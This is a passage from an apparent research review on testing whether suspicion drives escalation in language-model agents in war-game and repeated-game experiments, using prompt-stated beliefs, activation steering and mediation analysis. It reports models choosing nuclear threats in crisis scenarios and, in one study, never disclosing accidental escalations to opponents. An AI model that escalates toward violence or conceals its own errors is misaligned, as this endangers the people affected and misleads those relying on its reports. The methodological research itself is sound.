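Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, varied the wording while keeping the rest of the scenario fixed. They gave 76 crisis scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and, from the other two families Payne used, the later versions Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Some prompts added two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and one raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions made three of the eight models choose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often. The two sentences always appeared together, so either could have caused the increase.

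The role a model plays can matter in the same way. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the crisis was otherwise identical. A role that evokes an embattled, aggressive state could make a model both more suspicious and more violent, without either causing the other.

Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, with no live opponent and no separate record of belief, so their results do not measure whether suspicion grows or leads to escalation. They do show how unstable a single answer can be. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. A model's explanation for a nuclear threat may therefore justify a choice it would not make again. Payne's 21 games were long, but there were very few for each combination of players, roles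 and scenario.

### How opponents read accidents

Payne's accidents test whether a model mistakes a harmless intention for a hostile one. Any action at the level of nuclear signalling (125) or above could accidentally become one to three steps more extreme. This happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The affected model was prompted to consider telling its opponent about the accident, but no model did. In the responses Payne quotes, the opponents treated the accidents as evidence of the other side's character. He calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

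Whether an opponent was wrong to treat an accidental escalation as deliberate depends on how often the other side escalated on purpose. Both responses that Payne quotes followed accidents by Claude, and in one of them Gemini noted that Claude had exceeded its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Suppose that a tenth of Claude's nuclear-level actions were accidents and that it deliberately went beyond its signal in 60 per cent of the others, which is close to its recorded rate at the highest levels. An action beyond its signal would then be an accident with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.16, so an opponent that assumed intent would usually be right. If a rival with the same accident rate deliberately exceeded its signal in only 10 per cent of its other actions, the probability would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.53, and assuming intent would be wrong more often than not.

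The quoted assessments include no probability that the escalation was accidental, so they cannot be compared with this benchmark. They are evidence that models treated accidents as intentional, but not that the models were more suspicious than they should have been.

The accidents also create a false link between escalation and how high a model rates its own risk of misreading the situation. The probability of an accident was 5 per cent if the model had rated that risk as low, 10 per cent if medium and 15 per cent if high. Suppose a model always chooses a limited nuclear strike (450), and an accident is equally likely to raise this by one, two or three steps, to 575, 725 or 850. Its recorded actions would average about 463 when it stated a low risk and 490 when it stated a high one. Anyone who uses Payne's data to relate stated beliefs to escalation should therefore use the actions the models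 chose, before any accident.

Chance determined which of these actions became more extreme, so the accidents could also help answer the main question. A researcher could match turns on the chosen action and the stated risk, then compare the opponent's next assessment, forecast and move with and without an accident. A difference would show how much an unexpected escalation raises suspicion and retaliation. But the opponent also lost territory and forces when an action became more extreme, so a harsher reply could be a response to those losses rather than a new belief about the attacker.

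## Changing an agent's belief and observing what it does

An agent's suspicion and its attacks usually both depend on the record of play, so a correlation between them doesn't show that suspicion affects the attacks. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the agent's belief that the other player is hostile while keeping the record and payoffs the same. If the agent attacks in 20 per cent of games when that belief is set to 0.30 and in 60 per cent of the same games when it is set to 0.85, the change in belief explains the increase, provided that the researcher changed nothing else.

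That condition is hard to meet, because an agent's belief normally follows from the record. Researchers can separate the belief from the record by writing a belief into the prompt, by steering the agent's activations, or by replacing the belief input of a policy that has one. Each method may also change things other than the belief.

### What each method may also change

Writing a belief into the prompt is the simplest method and works even on models whose activations outsiders can't read. The researcher adds "There is an 85 per cent chance that your opponent is an aggressor" below the record of play and varies the number across copies of the same game. The model may treat this sentence as an instruction or as a hint about the answer the researcher wants. The word "aggressor" may also make a violent answer more likely regardless of the number.

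Testing many stated probabilities of an aggressor helps to detect this. With the first section's attack rates and stag-hunt payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defection becomes the best response when that probability exceeds about 0.78, because the predicted probability of an attack then exceeds two-thirds. A model that attacks as often when the stated probability is 10 per cent as when it is 90 per cent is responding to the wording.

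Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but the direction that the researcher adds may represent more than the belief. When Wu and Shi steered a model towards attributing a wish to harm, its ratings of other motives rose too. A particular risk with hostility is that steering will change the model's own readiness to attack as well as its view of the opponent.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, examined this overlap in Qwen 2.5-7B. They prompted the model to answer moral dilemmas altruistically or selfishly, then subtracted the average activations for the selfish answers from those for the altruistic ones to get an altruism vector. They built a second vector the same way for the expectation that others will be altruistic. When the model predicted how much another player would give it, the expectation vector shifted its predictions more than the altruism vector did. Sun and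 Zhang conclude that the two are partly distinct. Because they also partly overlap, a researcher studying suspicion should remove from the expectation vector whatever it shares with the altruism vector before recording the model's moves.

Stronger steering does not always produce a stronger belief. In a game where the model divided $100 with a player who had no say in the split, steering towards altruism raised the average gift from $15 to $55. Mild steering away from altruism made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger steering in that direction raised its gifts again. At extreme strengths, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese. In a trust game, steering towards forgiveness made the model's answers sound more forgiving but made its choices less forgiving. A study of aggression therefore has to count attacks rather than hostile phrases.

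The third method suits reinforcement-learning agents with a separate belief input. In Shen's game, a researcher could change the officer's stored probability that a traveller is an enemy from 0.5 to 0.8 without altering the traveller's movements. If the officer is close enough to succeed, it should now try to stop the traveller, because 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.67. The researcher knows where this belief is stored and what value it has, which is rarely true of a language model. However, the officer may never have encountered a belief of 0.8 alongside movements that justify 0.5 in training, so it may respond erratically. It may also react to the movements directly, in which case the new number replaces only part of the information it acts on.

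An opponent embedding is harder to alter cleanly than a single probability, because replacing a peaceful opponent's embedding with a hostile one's may also change the agent's information about the opponent's skill or habits. Petran and Edelkamp intervened on an opponent model by setting their agent's heatmap to zero, but they measured how much food the agent collected, not its aggression. To measure aggression, a researcher could swap the embeddings of a peaceful and a hostile opponent of equal skill and count how often the agent attacks on its next move.

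### Information that models fail to use

Before changing a model's belief, a researcher can measure how much the model would gain by acting on the belief it already has. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu did this for 1,000 repeated games with randomly drawn payoffs. They decoded each model's estimate of its opponent's strategy and calculated the best response to it. That response had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games.

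This count includes gains of any size. A model that chooses the better action with probability 0.9 earns slightly less on average than a player that always chooses it, so that game would count. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered only 34 per cent of the distance between random choice and perfect play. Acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96 per cent of the remaining gap.

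The opponent's strategy in these games can be approximated by counting its past actions, so a short program could have earned much of the same gain. Still, the models played badly despite having useful information. The comparison doesn't change any belief, so it cannot show what caused the models' moves.

The action labels also influenced those moves. When the best response was labelled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was labelled B, the probability was much lower. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. If A stood for attacking, a model with this preference would look aggressive even if it did not attribute hostility to its opponent, so experimenters should swap the labels in half of the games.

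Newer models did better in the simplest games. Acting on its stated beliefs would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in only 8.5 per cent of games with two actions, but in 28.1 per cent of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, mostly avoided the letter bias.

Reasoning may help a model act on its beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a locked door and no other player. They decoded the model's belief about its situation and estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under that belief. The average loss fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, although the decoded belief had become less certain. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred what the model valued from its own moves. The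 inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions.

### Steering towards a different opponent

To test whether the decoded beliefs influenced play, Sobotka and colleagues compared steered models with models in a counterfactual game, where the hidden fact really was different. In poker, for example, they recorded how a model played when its opponent held a stronger card. Then, in the original game, they added the probe's weights to the model's activations to suggest a stronger card, and checked whether its action probabilities moved closer to those in the counterfactual game. If a model bets with probability 0.6 in the original game and 0.2 in the counterfactual one, lowering the probability to 0.5 counts as a success and raising it to 0.65 as a failure.

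In the repeated games, steering moved play towards the target in around 70 per cent of 300 trials. Sobotka and colleagues put the chance rate at 50 per cent. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, the rate was close to 50 per cent. It was also about 50 per cent in The Chameleon, where the researchers had no trained probe for the secret word and suspected that their steering vector was poor.

The counterfactual game gives the researcher a target to compare the steered model's play with, so not every change in play has to count as an effect of belief. But the counterfactual game changes the record the model sees as well as its belief, because an opponent with a stronger card also bets differently. A steered model still has the old record in its prompt, so it might act on its new belief and still play differently from the target. The success rate also ignores the size of the change, counting a shift from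 0.60 to 0.59 as much as a shift from 0.60 to 0.20.

Steering can have little effect even when a model's beliefs influence its actions, because the researcher may have pushed in the wrong direction. Wu and Shi, for example, could not shift motive ratings in an orderly way with their probe's weights, although another direction worked. Suppose the probe's direction and the direction that affects the action have a cosine of 0.1, so they are almost at right angles. A push of 10 along the probe's direction then produces a movement of only 1 along the direction that affects the action, while the rest of the push disturbs other information.

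The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Sobotka and colleagues steered at the layer where their probe had worked best. For Llama and Qwen in the repeated games, this was layer 10, the earliest they tried. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026), a study of how a model chooses between two sentence structures, found that steering vectors from layer 10 did not reliably have the intended effect, while those from layer 15 onward did. Layer numbers don't carry over from one model to another, but the result shows that a weak effect at one layer does not rule out a strong effect at another.

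Sobotka and colleagues accept that a richer representation of the opponent may control the action. But they argue that the model's later layers can easily use anything a linear probe can decode, so a model that acts on something else is still failing to use accurate information. This defends their conclusion about poor play well, but it doesn't settle whether suspicion causes attacks. If a model attacks because of a suspicion stored along another direction, steering along the probe's direction won't change its attack rate, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the suspicion had no effect.

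An intervention can also come too late. In the grid world, the move that gpt-oss-20b preferred usually stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. When the reasoning stated a decision explicitly, the preference had typically settled 523 tokens earlier. A researcher who steers the model's belief only after it writes down its choice may find no effect only because the choice was already made.

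### Supplying a belief in words

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote each model's own decoded belief into its prompt. This changed the action probabilities a great deal, which suggests that the models had not already been acting fully on those beliefs. The models were more sensitive to beliefs in the prompt than to beliefs in their activations, but adding the beliefs to the prompt did not reliably improve their payoffs.

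The content of the belief may not explain the whole change. Stating the belief also weakened Llama's preference for the letter A, perhaps because the sentence made the model attend more to the opponent. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues moved parts of the model's reasoning from one decision to another and found that its choice matched the moved text. Because that text contains conclusions about what to do as well as beliefs about the situation, moving it changes more than the model's beliefs.

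A favourable belief about an opponent does not guarantee cooperation either. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play five repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and told each copy to expect that its opponent would probably follow it. The first version of the agent chose its action without reasoning. The second predicted the opponent's next move before choosing. The third inferred the opponent's whole strategy and simulated how different plans would fare against it. The table gives the percentage of late rounds (190 to 200) in which both copies followed the cooperative strategy.

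| How the agent chose | Prisoner's dilemma | All five games | All five games, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0 | 0 | 0–10 |
| After predicting the next move | 0 | 0 | 0–15 |
| After simulating plans against an inferred strategy | 99.5 | 99.5–100 | 73–79 |

With these payoffs, the same belief could lead to opposite moves. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 5. An agent that expects cooperation and considers only the next round should defect to earn 5 points instead of 3. But the cooperative strategy retaliates for three rounds after a defection, so defecting earns at most 5 points over four rounds, while cooperating earns 12. If a researcher gave a favourable belief to an agent that looks only one round ahead, cooperation would not increase, and the researcher might wrongly infer that the agent had rejected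 the belief.

All three versions of the agent had the favourable belief in their prompt, so Kang's experiment compares ways of reasoning and does not isolate the effect of the belief. Isolating it would require running each version with and without the sentence about the opponent. The belief described the opponent's strategy, which is part of its type, but did not give the opponent's motive for following it.

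### How much of an effect passes through belief

Mediation analysis estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose a researcher adds a hostile cue, such as a threatening message from the opponent, to randomly chosen games, and the rate of attacks rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The cue may have raised attributed hostility, or its violent language may have made a violent answer more likely. To distinguish these, the researcher runs the games again with the cue but holds the agent's belief about the opponent's hostility at the level it had without the cue. The table gives invented results.

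| Hostile cue | Agent's belief | Games with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | As it is without the cue | 20% |
| Present | As it is with the cue | 50% |
| Present | Held at its no-cue level | 40% |
| Absent | Raised to its cue level | 25% |

The cue adds 30 percentage points in total. Holding the belief down removes 10 of them, so a third of the effect passes through the belief. The other 20 points come from the cue affecting the action in some other way.

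In the last row, raising the belief without the cue adds only 5 points, or a sixth of the total. Both calculations are correct. They differ because, in this example, suspicion has a larger effect when the agent has also received a threat, perhaps because the threat gives it an excuse to attack. Reporting only one of the two figures would hide this.

Small experiments estimate these shares imprecisely. With 200 independent games in each condition, the 95 per cent interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 0 to 20 points. With 1,000 games in each condition, it runs from about 6 to 14 points.

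The calculation assumes that the intervention sets the belief the agent acts on and changes nothing else that affects attacks. If steering removes only half of the suspicion that the cue added, and attacks fall in proportion, the belief accounts for 20 points instead of 10. If steering also makes the model less aggressive in general, some of the 10 points come from that change rather than from the belief.

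The researcher also has to restore each record's own belief from the condition without the cue, not the average over all records. Suppose that without the cue, an agent in the stag hunt forecasts defection with probability 0.3 in half of the games and 0.9 in the rest. It defects only when the forecast is above the threshold of two-thirds, so it defects in half of the games. If the researcher sets every forecast to the average, 0.6, the agent never defects.

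An agent that reads a threatening message as a sign of fear may also expect an attack without attributing more hostility. Holding only attributed hostility at its no-cue level would leave this action forecast in place, and any attacks the agent makes because of it would be counted in the remaining 20 points. A further condition that also holds the action forecast at its no-cue level is needed to separate these attacks from the rest of the 20 points.

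### Controls

Steering experiments need control trials with random vectors as long as the steering vector, because any large disturbance can change a model's behaviour. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of what determines the language in which a model answers, used random vectors scaled to the length of its steering vector. Its model had 2,048 activations at each layer, and with that many dimensions a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to the steering vector.

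Trials with random vectors also measure the success rate expected by chance. Sobotka and colleagues assumed this rate was 50 per cent and do not report such trials. But suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.95, and a random vector makes it less certain, lowering that probability to 0.80. The model is now closer to any target below 0.875. When models start near certainty, random vectors could therefore succeed in well over half of the trials.

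A weak effect also needs a control experiment. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues found that the activation edits they tried during the model's reasoning gave only limited control over its move. This could mean that the edited information hardly affects the move, or that no edit of that size at those layers would have changed it. Adding a direction already known to change the model's moves would help distinguish between these explanations.

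Another control is a cue that makes attacking more profitable without making the opponent seem more hostile. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the researcher could raise the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 4. The probability of an attack above which the agent should defect then falls from two-thirds to one-half. An agent that correctly forecasts an attack with probability 0.58 should switch from cooperating to defecting, although its belief about the opponent has not changed. If the measure of attributed hostility also rises, it may be detecting the agent's own temptation or intention to attack. If resetting the supposed belief also prevents these attacks, the intervention is suppressing aggression in general.

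A researcher who knows the opponents' types can choose meaningful levels for the belief. In the first section's example, the correct probability that the opponent is an aggressor after one attack is 0.63, and an agent with that belief should cooperate. Raising the belief to 0.85 should make it defect. If the researcher raises it when the opponent is a security-seeker, any resulting attack comes from the false belief and not from something the agent has correctly detected.

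The agent's first move after the intervention gives the clearest measure of the belief's effect, because later moves also depend on the opponent's replies. If the security-seeker retaliates, the agent sees more attacks and gains new evidence for the suspicion the researcher planted. To test whether one false belief can start a lasting conflict, the researcher can remove the intervention after that first move, let the game continue, and compare it with games in which the agent's belief stayed at 0.63.
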